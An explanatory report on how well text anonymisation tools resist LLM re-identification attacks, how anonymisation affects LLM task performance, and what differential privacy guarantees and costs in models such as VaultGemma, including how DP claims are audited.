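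Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the loop needs or the damage it does to the text. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) adds a component that checks whether the result is still useful, and transfers the anonymization ability to smaller models. *GRASP* (2026) trains a single model to rewrite text, then attack and judge its own rewrites. A small model that does all of this could run locally, so the private text would not have to be sent elsewhere.

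### Testing for re-identification

The benchmark *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether someone could still identify the person in a text after a tool has tried to anonymize it. The researchers built it because counting the details a tool finds can be misleading. A tool that removes "female" and "California" but leaves a date of birth has found two of the three details but missed the one that narrows the search most.

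The researchers started from US census records, which contain no names. For each artificial person, they took a real combination of five indirect identifiers from a list of nine, including state, date of birth, occupation and marital status. They kept only combinations that would give an attacker a more than 90% chance of picking out the right person in the US population. Then they added one invented direct identifier, such as a phone number, and had GPT-4.1 work these details into a transcript of a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting.

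The test covered 100 people and had three levels of difficulty. Some transcripts stated the details plainly, and others disguised them, for example with slang or unusual formatting. The third set only implied them, so the researchers left out direct identifiers such as phone numbers, which people don't hint at.

After each tool had treated the transcripts, GPT-4.1 acted as the attacker and guessed the details. The benchmark counts a person as re-identified in either of two cases:

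- The attacker recovers a direct identifier.
- The indirect identifiers it recovers give it more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person.

The second threshold corresponds to hiding among five people who all match the description, a common rule for releasing health data.

| Treatment | Plain | Disguised | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Average of the tools in the main test | 44% | 69% | 28% |
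| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure, Microsoft's commercial tool | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, one pass with a prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, same prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| Iterative anonymiser, told which traits to hide | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Iterative anonymiser, told a random five of them | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Iterative anonymiser, given Presidio's generic list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

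The figures are the share of people re-identified, so lower is better. Each is based on about 100 transcripts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The people studied had details that made them nearly unique, so the average letter writer would be harder to re-identify.

Azure scores well partly because it deletes so much, including words that identify nobody. GPT-4.1 left the text closer to the original. Its rate more than doubled, from 26% with plain identifiers to 58% with disguised ones, so the table doesn't support the claim in the introduction to *RAT-Bench* that LLM tools perform equally well on both. When identifiers were plain, the tools usually caught direct ones, such as a phone number or name, but failed on indirect ones. The rule-based tools often missed the direct ones too when they were disguised.

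The iterative anonymiser did best by far when the researchers gave it the exact list of fifteen traits that the benchmark uses. When it was given Presidio's generic list instead, the attacker re-identified 56% of people, about twice as many as after a single pass by GPT-4.1, which also cost less to run. In practice, ordinary users don't supply a list of the clues in a letter, so the generic result is probably closer to what they would get.

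A longer list may partly solve this problem. When Krčo and colleagues added ten irrelevant traits to the correct fifteen, the rate for plain identifiers rose only from 2% to 8%, and the rate for implied ones fell. Listing too many traits seems to do far less damage than listing too few. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a system called AURA, which expands the list for each transcript before it masks and reconstructs the sensitive passages. The paper's tests suggest that the expanded list makes people harder to identify and the reconstruction keeps the text useful.

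The low rates in the column for implied details owe little to the tools, since treatment lowered the average only from 32% to 28%. The attacker had failed on two-thirds of these transcripts before any treatment, which may be due more to the attacker's limits than to the text. The attacker, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025 and had no web search. Krčo and colleagues tried newer GPT models, but GPT-5 often refused to guess.

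### Newer attackers

Wen and Li tested whether models from 2026 with web search could identify people from treated text, using the same 143 artificial interviews on which they had tried an instruction not to identify anyone. The table shows how often the models still named the right person. GPT-4.1 Mini is a smaller relative of RAT-Bench's attacker, and Kimi K3 is a recent model that anyone can download.

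| Treatment | Characters changed | Average of 12 set-ups | GPT-4.1 Mini with search | Kimi K3 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 42.0% | 97.2% |
| Presidio masking | 0.42% | 62.0% | 26.6% | 85.3% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 18.9% | 65.0% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 15.4% | 56.6% |
| Deleting passages that a trained model flags | 2.64% | 35.1% | 11.2% | 54.5% |

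After Presidio anonymised the text, GPT-4.1 Mini could still identify about a quarter of these people, while Kimi K3 could identify 85%. A test using only GPT-4.1 Mini would therefore have understated the risk. The RAT-Bench figures could understate it in the same way, although the two tests differ too much to convert the results directly. Wen and Li did not test the iterative anonymiser.

Masking failed to anonymize these interviews because they contained few names. A job description, a project and a number of years were often enough to identify the interviewee. Paraphrasing made the wording less distinctive but left those facts in place.

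False details worked better, but some attackers noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and stuck with the right name. False details also mislead honest readers and can point to the wrong person. When an attacker had the right name in its search results but chose another answer, it usually named a specific, innocent person.

The last row comes from a more promising idea, learning from successful attacks. Wen and Li collected the attackers' search queries and, where available, their reasoning, and had an LLM mark the phrases that had given each person away. They then trained a small model to find such phrases in new interviews. Deleting these phrases cut the attacks' average success rate to 35.1%, compared with 62.0% for Presidio. The method changed about six times as much text as Presidio, though still under 3%. The test interviews came from the same collection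 as the training ones, so the method may work less well on other kinds of text.

### Other languages

Anonymization tools that rely on name recognition tend to be less effective outside English, while LLMs remain fairly effective. Krčo and colleagues found that the re-identification rate on plain identifiers was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese after Presidio anonymized the text. After GPT-4.1 anonymized it, the rate was between 24% and 26% in all three languages.

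In *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the benchmark with Malaysian names, addresses and identity numbers. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the attacker. They measured how much of the original wording remained using BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences. A score of 1 means the text is unchanged.

| Tool | Malaysian English, plain | Malaysian English, disguised | Bahasa Malaysia, plain | Bahasa Malaysia, disguised | BLEU, Bahasa Malaysia |
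|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 40% | 50% | 52% | 28% | 0.17 |
| Privacy Filter | 18% | 59% | 42% | 83% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's prompt | 21% | 24% | 20% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Rescriber's prompt | 21% | 31% | 8% | 37% | 0.77 |

Presidio deleted most of the text in Bahasa Malaysia and still left half of the people identifiable from plain details. Privacy Filter kept the text intact but missed many details in unfamiliar formats. It did slightly better than Claude Haiku on standard English, at a fraction of the size, so a government office that tested only standard English could easily pick it for the wrong job.

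The Malaysian results may overstate how well the tools hide implied details. In English, Rescriber's prompt cut re-identification from 35% to 1%, and Presidio cut it to 2%. The first transcripts had contained so few usable clues that the attacker identified only 5% of people, so the researchers added clues to 61 of the 100 by hand. Those clues may have been easier to remove than the ones people reveal without thinking.

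Evidence on how well Privacy Filter works in non-Latin scripts conflicts. Uppala measured an F1 of 0.04 for names in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian, while OpenAI reported 0.88 for Arabic and 0.90 for Russian on its own artificial data. Uppala's texts came from a general name-recognition benchmark, which probably includes many public figures, whom the filter is supposed to leave alone. Even in English, the filter scored only 0.40 on that benchmark. Its actual accuracy is likely between the two sets of results. When OpenAI tested simple sentences that indicated what each detail was before giving it, recall was 96% in English but 72% in Arabic and 79% in Russian.

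### What anonymised text is still good for

Many organisations anonymise text before giving it to an LLM, for instance to summarise complaints or answer questions about a file. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the model's performance. They gave five models 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, once in the original wording and once with names, places and similar details replaced by numbered placeholders. "London" became location 1 wherever it appeared, and "Berlin" became location 2. They put the original details back before marking the answers.

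The damage depended mainly on the task. GPT-4o mini's score for answering questions from a set of supplied documents fell from 0.80 to 0.32, but its score for reasoning through long stories, which were also full of names, stayed at 0.70. Averaged over all eleven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-72B, one of the two strongest models, lost 6.9 percentage points, and the weakest model lost 2.3. Deußer and colleagues suggest that stronger models use specific names more. These are all old models, and newer ones may lose less or more.

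Some of the loss came from hiding information that wasn't private. In a question about solar eclipses, the tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with placeholders, so the model could not determine which body blocked which and chose the wrong answer. In another case, the tool hid two exchange rates, and the model answered that the euro had fallen when it had risen. A more precise tool would have left both questions unchanged. But personal details can also matter to an answer, as when a doctor needs a patient's exact age.

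On a benchmark of common misconceptions, four of the five models did better with placeholders, perhaps because familiar names trigger familiar errors.

The way a tool hides names greatly affects a model's score. On the long stories, GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original text (in a separate comparison), 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 when every city became "city", and 0.52 when every detail became the same blank. With identical blanks, the model can't tell two suspects apart. Telling it that someone had anonymised the text made no noticeable difference.

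Realistic substitutes also preserve these distinctions. Albanese and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer questions about 50 customer conversations, such as who was involved and whether the customer was dissatisfied. When the better of their two local models made the substitutions, 95% of the answers matched those for the original text, compared with 61% after Presidio. As in the study by Deußer and colleagues, this depended on a table linking the invented names to the real ones, which was used to restore the real names in the answers. Anyone with the table can do the same to the whole text, so as long as the table exists, the conversations are pseudonymous and not anonymous, however well the LLM chose the substitutes.

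## What does differential privacy guarantee in an AI model, and at what cost?

Tests of an anonymisation tool go out of date when stronger attackers arrive. Differential privacy (DP) sets a mathematical limit on how much any attacker, present or future, can learn from the inclusion of one person's data. Engineers add enough random noise to a computation that the result would be almost as likely without that data. In 2025 Google used DP to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. The limit appears to hold, but it covers single passages of text rather than all of one person's data, and VaultGemma scores roughly as well as a model from 2019.

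### The definition

Exact statistics can reveal private information even when each one looks harmless. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, give the example of a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees. It then hires Rick and updates the average to $505,000. Anyone can multiply each average by the number of employees, subtract one total from the other, and find that Rick earns $630,000. If the company had added noise to both averages, nobody could tell how much of the rise was due to Rick.

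Differential privacy makes this idea exact. Take a procedure M that turns a dataset into a partly random output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D might be a clinic's records with a patient called Ana, and D′ the same records without her.

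- M(D) is the output, which could be a published count or a trained model.
- Pr means probability. Only the noise is random here, and the data are fixed.
- S is any set of outputs, such as "every count above 40" or "every model that completes Ana's name with her phone number".
- ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely an output can become because Ana is in the data. The limit is a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718. At ε = 0 the output can't depend on the data at all, which makes it perfectly private and useless.
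- δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that break the ε limit. Fioretto and colleagues recommend keeping it far below one divided by the number of records.

The rule also applies with D and D′ swapped, so it limits what an output can reveal about Ana's absence as well as her presence.

### A noisy count

Suppose the clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have HIV. Ana can change that count by at most 1, so the noise has to hide a difference of 1. The clinic adds a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The probability density of a noise value x is (ε/2) · e^(−ε|x|), and the average size of the error is 1/ε.

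Say the true count is 40 with Ana and 39 without her, and the clinic publishes 42.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1 | 10 |
| 95% of errors are smaller than | 3 | 30 |
| Relative likelihood of publishing 42 with Ana | 0.068 | 0.041 |
| Relative likelihood of publishing 42 without Ana | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| Ratio of the two | 2.72 | 1.11 |
| Certainty that Ana is included, for someone who began at 50% | 73% | 52% |

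At ε = 1 the published figure is still useful, but it shifts an outsider's opinion about Ana. At ε = 0.1 the outsider learns almost nothing about her, but also little about the clinic, since the figure could easily have come out as 20 or 60. The same noise would hardly matter in a national count of 40,000, so differential privacy suits statements about large groups.

### Why better attackers don't help

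The definition covers every set of outputs, so it covers every test an attacker could run on them. Suppose someone writes a program that combines the clinic's figure with a voter list to guess whether Ana has HIV. The program outputs "yes" for some set of published figures. Whatever that set is, including Ana's record can raise its probability to at most e^ε times what it would be without her record, plus δ. Researchers call this property post-processing immunity.

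The limit holds even if the attacker knows every other patient's record, understands the software and has unlimited computing power. But the clinic must keep the raw records secure and add the noise correctly, and checking that the noise was added correctly is a separate problem.

Repeated use weakens the protection. If a clinic answers two questions about the same patients, one at ε₁ and one at ε₂, the two answers together satisfy differential privacy at ε₁ + ε₂, which is why engineers speak of a privacy budget. If the clinic answers the same question 100 times at ε = 0.1, with fresh noise each time, the total is ε = 10. But an attacker who averages the answers only reduces the typical error to about that of a single answer at ε = 1, so the simple sum considerably overstates the privacy loss in this case. More careful accounting gives a lower total ε in exchange for a small δ. Training an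 AI model with differential privacy would be impractical without it.

Some harms fall outside the definition of differential privacy. Fioretto and colleagues imagine that Rick, a smoker, joins a 1950s study that finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and his insurer raises his premium. The study would have reached the same conclusion without him, so the increase does not violate differential privacy.

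A model trained with differential privacy can still learn that people who write in a certain way tend to vote for a certain party, and someone can still use it to guess a stranger's politics. The method addresses memorisation but does little to prevent such inferences. The developer also still gathers and holds the original text.

### Adding noise to training

A trained model is also an output computed from data, so the definition of differential privacy applies to it. The usual way to meet that definition is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016.

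In ordinary training, a model makes predictions about a batch of examples. For each example, software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. It averages the gradients, adjusts the parameters a little and moves on to the next batch. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and leave a strong trace in the model. DP-SGD prevents this in five steps:

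1. Draw a batch of examples at random.
2. Calculate each example's gradient separately and clip it. Any gradient longer than a chosen limit C shrinks to length C but keeps its direction. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise from a bell curve to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
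4. Divide by the batch size B and adjust the parameters.
5. Repeat with a new batch, while a program called a privacy accountant keeps track of the total ε and δ.

As a formula, each adjustment uses

g̃ = (1/B) · (clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + … + clip(g_B) + noise)

Clipping limits how much any example can change the total, as the "at most 1" limit did in the clinic example. Because the model is computed only from noisy totals, the guarantee also covers everything the model later generates. Drawing batches at random strengthens the guarantee, because an attacker doesn't know which batches contained a given example.

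Ertan and van Dijk (2026) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that DP-SGD needs a minimum amount of noise to protect privacy. If training makes one pass through the data in M updates, the noise level σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M), or an attacker who sees every noisy update can tell fairly reliably whether a given example was used. The minimum is 0.23 for 10,000 updates and 0.19 for a million, so dividing the data into more updates barely lowers it. In their experiments, even this minimum reduced accuracy substantially.

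The theorem rules out less than the paper's title suggests. For 10,000 updates, Ertan and van Dijk's formula implies that an attacker facing less noise than the minimum could guess correctly about 73% of the time. ε = 1 allows the same accuracy, and many practitioners would be happy with that. The larger problem arises when training makes several passes through the data, in which case they report that standard accounting can put ε far above 10.

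They also point out that the proof assumes an unrealistically well-informed attacker, since hardly anyone sees the individual updates of a training run. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) similarly objects that DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the model's weights (its trained parameters), whereas a company's chatbot normally exposes only its answers. DP-SGD may therefore sacrifice more for privacy than such a chatbot requires. This objection is weaker for VaultGemma, because anyone can download its weights.

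### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, released in September 2025, on the same 13 trillion tokens as its earlier model Gemma 2 (VaultGemma Team, 2025). The text was mostly English and included web pages, code and scientific articles. Google split it into about 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens each. Training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 of Google's chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The noise multiplier was 0.61, well above Ertan and van Dijk's minimum. The resulting privacy guarantee was ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence.

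VaultGemma's δ is about one divided by 13 billion, the number of sequences it was trained on, and Fioretto and colleagues would want δ to be much smaller than that. In theory, a procedure with this δ could completely expose about one of those sequences. This is a minor concern, because the protection from DP-SGD's bell-curve noise weakens gradually in unlikely cases rather than failing abruptly. The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, is another small gap, because Google had built it earlier without differential privacy.

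The cost shows up in the scores. The table gives percentages from the technical report, matched to the labelled scores in Google's model card.

| Test | Random guessing | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, harder school science | 25 | 26.5 | 39.8 | 38.3 |
| ARC-Easy, easier school science | 25 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 71.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 25 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 61.0 |
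| PIQA, physical common sense | 50 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 77.4 |
| SocialIQA, social situations | 33 | 46.2 | not given | 49.3 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 50 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | about 0 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 39.8 |

Gemma 3, Google's model of the same size trained without differential privacy, scores higher than VaultGemma on every test. Its lead is largest on general knowledge, where VaultGemma answers about one question in nine correctly. On the harder science questions, VaultGemma does little better than guessing. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training methods, since VaultGemma follows the older Gemma 2.

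Sinha and McKenna (2025), in the blog post announcing VaultGemma, judge the model about as useful as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. That is a little generous. GPT-2, released in 2019, six years before VaultGemma, scores 2.5 to 13 points higher on three of the six tests reported for both models. VaultGemma leads by more than a point only on general knowledge. However, GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score looks odd because it is higher than Gemma 3's.

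### Why private models are small and their batches huge

The noise in step 3 has to hide one example, whatever the batch size, so a larger batch needs about the same total noise. Dividing by B in step 4 then leaves less noise in the average. The useful part of the average doesn't shrink in the same way, because each new example adds its own gradient to the total.

VaultGemma's settings show how much batch size matters. With a noise multiplier of 0.61 and a billion parameters, a batch of 1,024 sequences would produce noise about 19 times as long as the longest average gradient that clipping allows. With 518,000 sequences, the noise is about 4% of that gradient's length. This calculation keeps the multiplier fixed, and *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) supports that simplification for training runs like this one, with a small multiplier and few passes through the data. In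 that paper's language-model experiments, the privacy noise was 26 to 192 times as large as the upper bound on the random error from using a batch instead of the whole dataset.

Large batches use up computing power that could have paid for a larger model. The number of calculations in training is roughly

6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × updates

so a developer with a fixed budget who wants a batch 100 times larger has to save elsewhere. Google shortened VaultGemma's sequences to 1,024 tokens partly for this reason. Extra parameters also bring extra noise, because step 3 adds a random number for each one, while clipping limits the length of each gradient regardless of its size.

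McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out the best compromise. They trained versions of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters, at 18 levels of noise. They always used batches of 1,024 and calculated the results for other batch sizes by assuming that the ratio of noise to batch size matters most.

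With a budget of 10²² calculations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, while the best ordinary model would have had about 10 billion. The usual guideline for ordinary training is about 20 tokens of text per parameter, but McKenna and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 100,000 for private training at ε between 1 and 10. VaultGemma was within that range. It processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter by going through its 13 trillion tokens about four times.

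More computing power eventually stops improving a differentially private model. With 100 million contributors and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues estimate that the best achievable model has 114 million parameters and needs about 10²⁰ calculations to train. To improve on it, a developer needs more people's data or a weaker guarantee. Weakening the guarantee may not help much, though. Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against membership inference (working out whether a record was in the training data), the best ratio of tokens to parameters was closer to the ratio for ε = 1 than to the ratio for ordinary training.

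McKenna and colleagues suggest gathering data from a billion people and accepting an ε of about 10 to train a billion-parameter model well. Differentially private training therefore favours companies that already hold data about huge numbers of people and gives them a reason to collect more.

BERT is small and old, so these rules could have failed on a modern model. Google revised them before training VaultGemma, and the revised rules predicted the final training error to within 1%.

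### Passages or people

Every DP guarantee has a privacy unit, the amount of data whose presence it hides. The clinic's unit was one patient. VaultGemma's is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words. Google's software combined short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several, so a sequence doesn't necessarily correspond to one document, let alone to all of one person's data.

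If the same information occurs in several sequences, the guarantee for all of them together is weaker. Researchers call this weaker guarantee group privacy. Fioretto and colleagues prove it for δ = 0 by removing one record at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an output by up to a factor of e^ε, so k removals can change it by up to a factor of e^(kε). This matters for VaultGemma because Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit.

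| Copies of a sequence | Total ε | Largest change in probability | Highest certainty for an attacker who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 times | 98% |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 times | 99.995% |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million times | 99.9999% |

The table leaves out δ, which also grows. Applying the definition seven times in a row multiplies δ by 1 + e² + e⁴ + … + e¹², or about 190,000, which brings it to 0.00002. These are upper limits, and a real attacker would probably learn much less, but the guarantee at ε = 14 is too weak to be useful.

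This explains an apparent contradiction over whether VaultGemma memorises text. Google took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when Google allowed errors in up to 10% of the tokens. All the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison reproduced some passages. The model card says the result "strongly validates" the training method.

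*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) reports a similar test on harder material. The test used 14,460 strings that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. The first half of each string was always followed by the same second half. The table shows how often each model completed a string exactly.

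| Model | One attempt | Best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.7% | not given |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 13.6% | not given |

Both results fit the guarantee. A passage drawn at random from 13 trillion tokens has probably appeared only once or a few times, so its ε is 2 or a small multiple of 2. A string that occurs at least five times in the Pile may occur many more times in Google's larger collection, and Google may have sampled some of those documents repeatedly. Five documents sampled seven times each would make 35 copies and a total ε of 70. Sinha and McKenna had explained in the announcement that VaultGemma can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. Diwan and colleagues also accept that the guarantee did not cover their attack.

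Each test is weaker evidence than it first appears. Ordinary models rarely memorise passages they have seen only once, so Google's test was easy to pass, although Google's other models narrowly failed it. Diwan and colleagues conclude that differential privacy reduced memorisation by about 30%, but they had no ordinary model of the same size and trained on the same data to compare with VaultGemma. Gemma 2 is twice as big, and larger models memorise more, while Llama 3.2 was trained on different text.

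Diwan and colleagues didn't count how many of the roughly 1,100 strings that VaultGemma completed contained anything private, which is the more important question for privacy. One of their examples is the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that programmers use to identify a file. Nobody could guess such a string, so it is good evidence of memorisation, but it probably isn't personal. In Barmina and colleagues' tests, much of the text that ordinary models copied was licences, code and templates, so the private share of VaultGemma's strings is probably small too.

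Repeated text can still expose personal details. An e-mail signature with a home phone number appears under every message its owner posts to a public mailing list, and gossip sites copy one another's stories. Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 prompts such as "You can contact Sarah via email at" and found that two answers contained details of real people, including a council employee in London. They acknowledge that this does not prove memorisation, because they could not search Google's training data. The six templates and ten first names they used also allow only 60 different prompts. Since they set the model to give the same answer to the same prompt every time, both hits could have come from one prompt.

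A guarantee for each person would deal with the signature. Under VaultGemma's rule, someone who wrote 50 messages in 50 different sequences has a total ε of 100, which offers practically no protection. If the guarantee applied to each person, ε = 2 would cover all 50 messages together. Sinha and McKenna agree that a per-person guarantee is better when a developer knows which data belong to whom, as an e-mail provider does. Web text rarely comes with that information, and even a guarantee based on a perfect list of authors would not protect people whom others write about.

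### Invented facts

A model that can't learn much from any single passage will also miss facts that few passages contain, and it may then make something up. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles. Another model split each generated article into claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that the real article supported.

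| Subject | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random topics | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

The science result is the most worrying. Wikipedia's editors created those articles after 2020, so they were probably in VaultGemma's training data and could not have been in GPT-2's, yet VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2.

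Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy, the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so the model seems to have learned few or none of the new facts. The losses on science topics were smaller. GPT-J retained facts it already knew despite the noise, which suggests that private fine-tuning mostly keeps a model from learning new facts without erasing old ones.

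Private models may make more mistakes because they are weaker overall, which probably explains part of VaultGemma's result. It explains the fine-tuning result less well, because the private version of GPT-J often predicted the wording of the science articles better than the ordinary version did while getting fewer facts right. Ramesh and colleagues found that noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong names and dates more likely. A developer who checks only how well a private model predicts text could miss these factual errors.

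In a final experiment, they taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it didn't learn even the facts that appeared that often. The exact thresholds probably don't carry over to VaultGemma, which had far more data and could therefore use much larger batches. But a hospital with a few thousand records is closer in scale to this experiment than to VaultGemma.

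### Unequal losses

Noise does more damage to small groups. Fioretto and colleagues show this for a table of counts at ε = 0.5, where the average error is 2. An error of that size is only 0.2% of the count for a region with 1,000 residents in some age group, but 50% for a region with four.

Noise in training can similarly obscure a dialect that few people write, because the dialect contributes few gradients to each batch. Its examples may also have unusually large gradients, because the model predicts them badly, and clipping removes more of what the model could have learned from them. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov reported that differential privacy reduces accuracy unequally across groups. Neither VaultGemma's technical report nor its model card breaks down the scores by dialect or group, so the size of the effect in that model is unknown.

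The people for whom the model loses the most accuracy may also need the protection most, because members of small groups are easier to single out.

### After VaultGemma

Google described VaultGemma at its release as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy, and nobody seems to have announced a larger one since. In a June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026) still used it as their evidence that the method works at production scale. Most of the talk dealt with applying differential privacy only when a company fine-tunes an existing model on its own data.

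That costs far less than starting from scratch, and it protects the stage that worries Mireshghallah and Li most. But the data from the first stage stay unprotected, and the *VaultGemma* report warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. A hospital could get a guarantee for both stages by fine-tuning VaultGemma with differential privacy, but it would be starting with a model that correctly answers about one trivia question in nine.

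## Can AI check whether a differential privacy claim is true?

A guarantee such as VaultGemma's holds only if the proof is right and the software adds the noise the proof requires. Researchers have found mistakes in both proofs and software, and users rarely notice them because a result with too little noise looks more accurate. AI models can now catch many of these errors. But in the main test so far, the top-scoring model approved about one in ten false claims about research algorithms, so its approval is not enough by itself.

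### Half the noise

The clinic publishes its HIV count at ε = 1. One person can change the count by at most 1, so its sensitivity is 1. The scale of the Laplace noise should be the sensitivity divided by ε, which is also 1. But a programmer might set the scale to 0.5 by mistake.

| | Correct noise | Half the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the count | 1 | 0.5 |
| Most that Ana's record can change the probability of a result | 2.72 times | 7.39 times |
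| True ε | 1 | 2 |
| Highest certainty that Ana is included, for someone who began at 50% | 73% | 88% |

The clinic still advertises ε = 1 but provides the weaker guarantee of ε = 2. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, found a similar error in real software, MOSTLY AI's tool for generating artificial data. For some columns of numbers, the software ran two noisy calculations that each used ε of the privacy budget, but it counted only one.

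### Formal proofs

The most reliable check is a proof that a computer has verified line by line. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) presents SampCert, a library built in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. SampCert's more than 12,000 lines of proof cover the rules for combining private calculations and the programs that generate Laplace and bell-curve noise. Amazon Web Services uses these noise generators in its differential privacy products.

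Noise generators need this care because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that this can destroy the guarantee. A typical generator can produce only certain values, and adding them to 40 gives a slightly different set of results from adding them to 39. If 41.3072 is possible with Ana in the data but impossible without her, anyone who sees it knows she is in the data, and no value of ε describes the protection. Mironov's attack worked on all four general-purpose libraries he tested. SampCert avoids the problem by generating noise with exact whole-number arithmetic.

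In *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit*, Susag and Hsu (2026) automated the search for this flaw. Their tool computes the exact probability of every result a program can produce. It found results that the standard Laplace method could produce from one of two inputs but not the other, and it verified Mironov's proposed repair, which rounds results to a coarse grid. However, the experiments compared only the inputs 0 and 1, and they used 16-bit numbers, which are far less precise than the 64-bit numbers in most statistical software. They therefore prove much less about the repair than the abstract suggests.

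Chatterjee, Goharshady and Žikelić (2026) explain in *SuperDP* that the general problem is undecidable, meaning no program can settle it for every algorithm, so researchers build separate tools to prove claims and to refute them. SuperDP is a tool for refuting claims, and one of its examples is a survey about cheating in which each student secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads and answers at random on tails. Cheaters say yes 75% of the time, and other students do so 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so a claim of ε = 1, which allows a ratio of only 2.72, is false.

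Most developers use neither kind of tool. Cebere and colleagues say that formal languages for privacy are hard to learn and to fit into existing software.

### Statistical tests

An auditor can also run the program many times on two neighbouring datasets, one with Ana and one without, and try to tell the results apart. Differential privacy requires that

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with Ana that the auditor correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of runs without her that the auditor wrongly says include her. With half the noise, the clinic publishes 40 or more in 50% of runs when Ana is in the data and in 6.8% when she isn't. At ε = 1, an FPR of 6.8% allows a TPR of at most 18.4%, so the claim fails.

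Passing such a test proves little, because another pair of datasets or a cleverer auditor might have exposed a leak. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that, for any private training method, someone could build another whose models pass every practical outside test but reveal the training data to whoever holds a secret key. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

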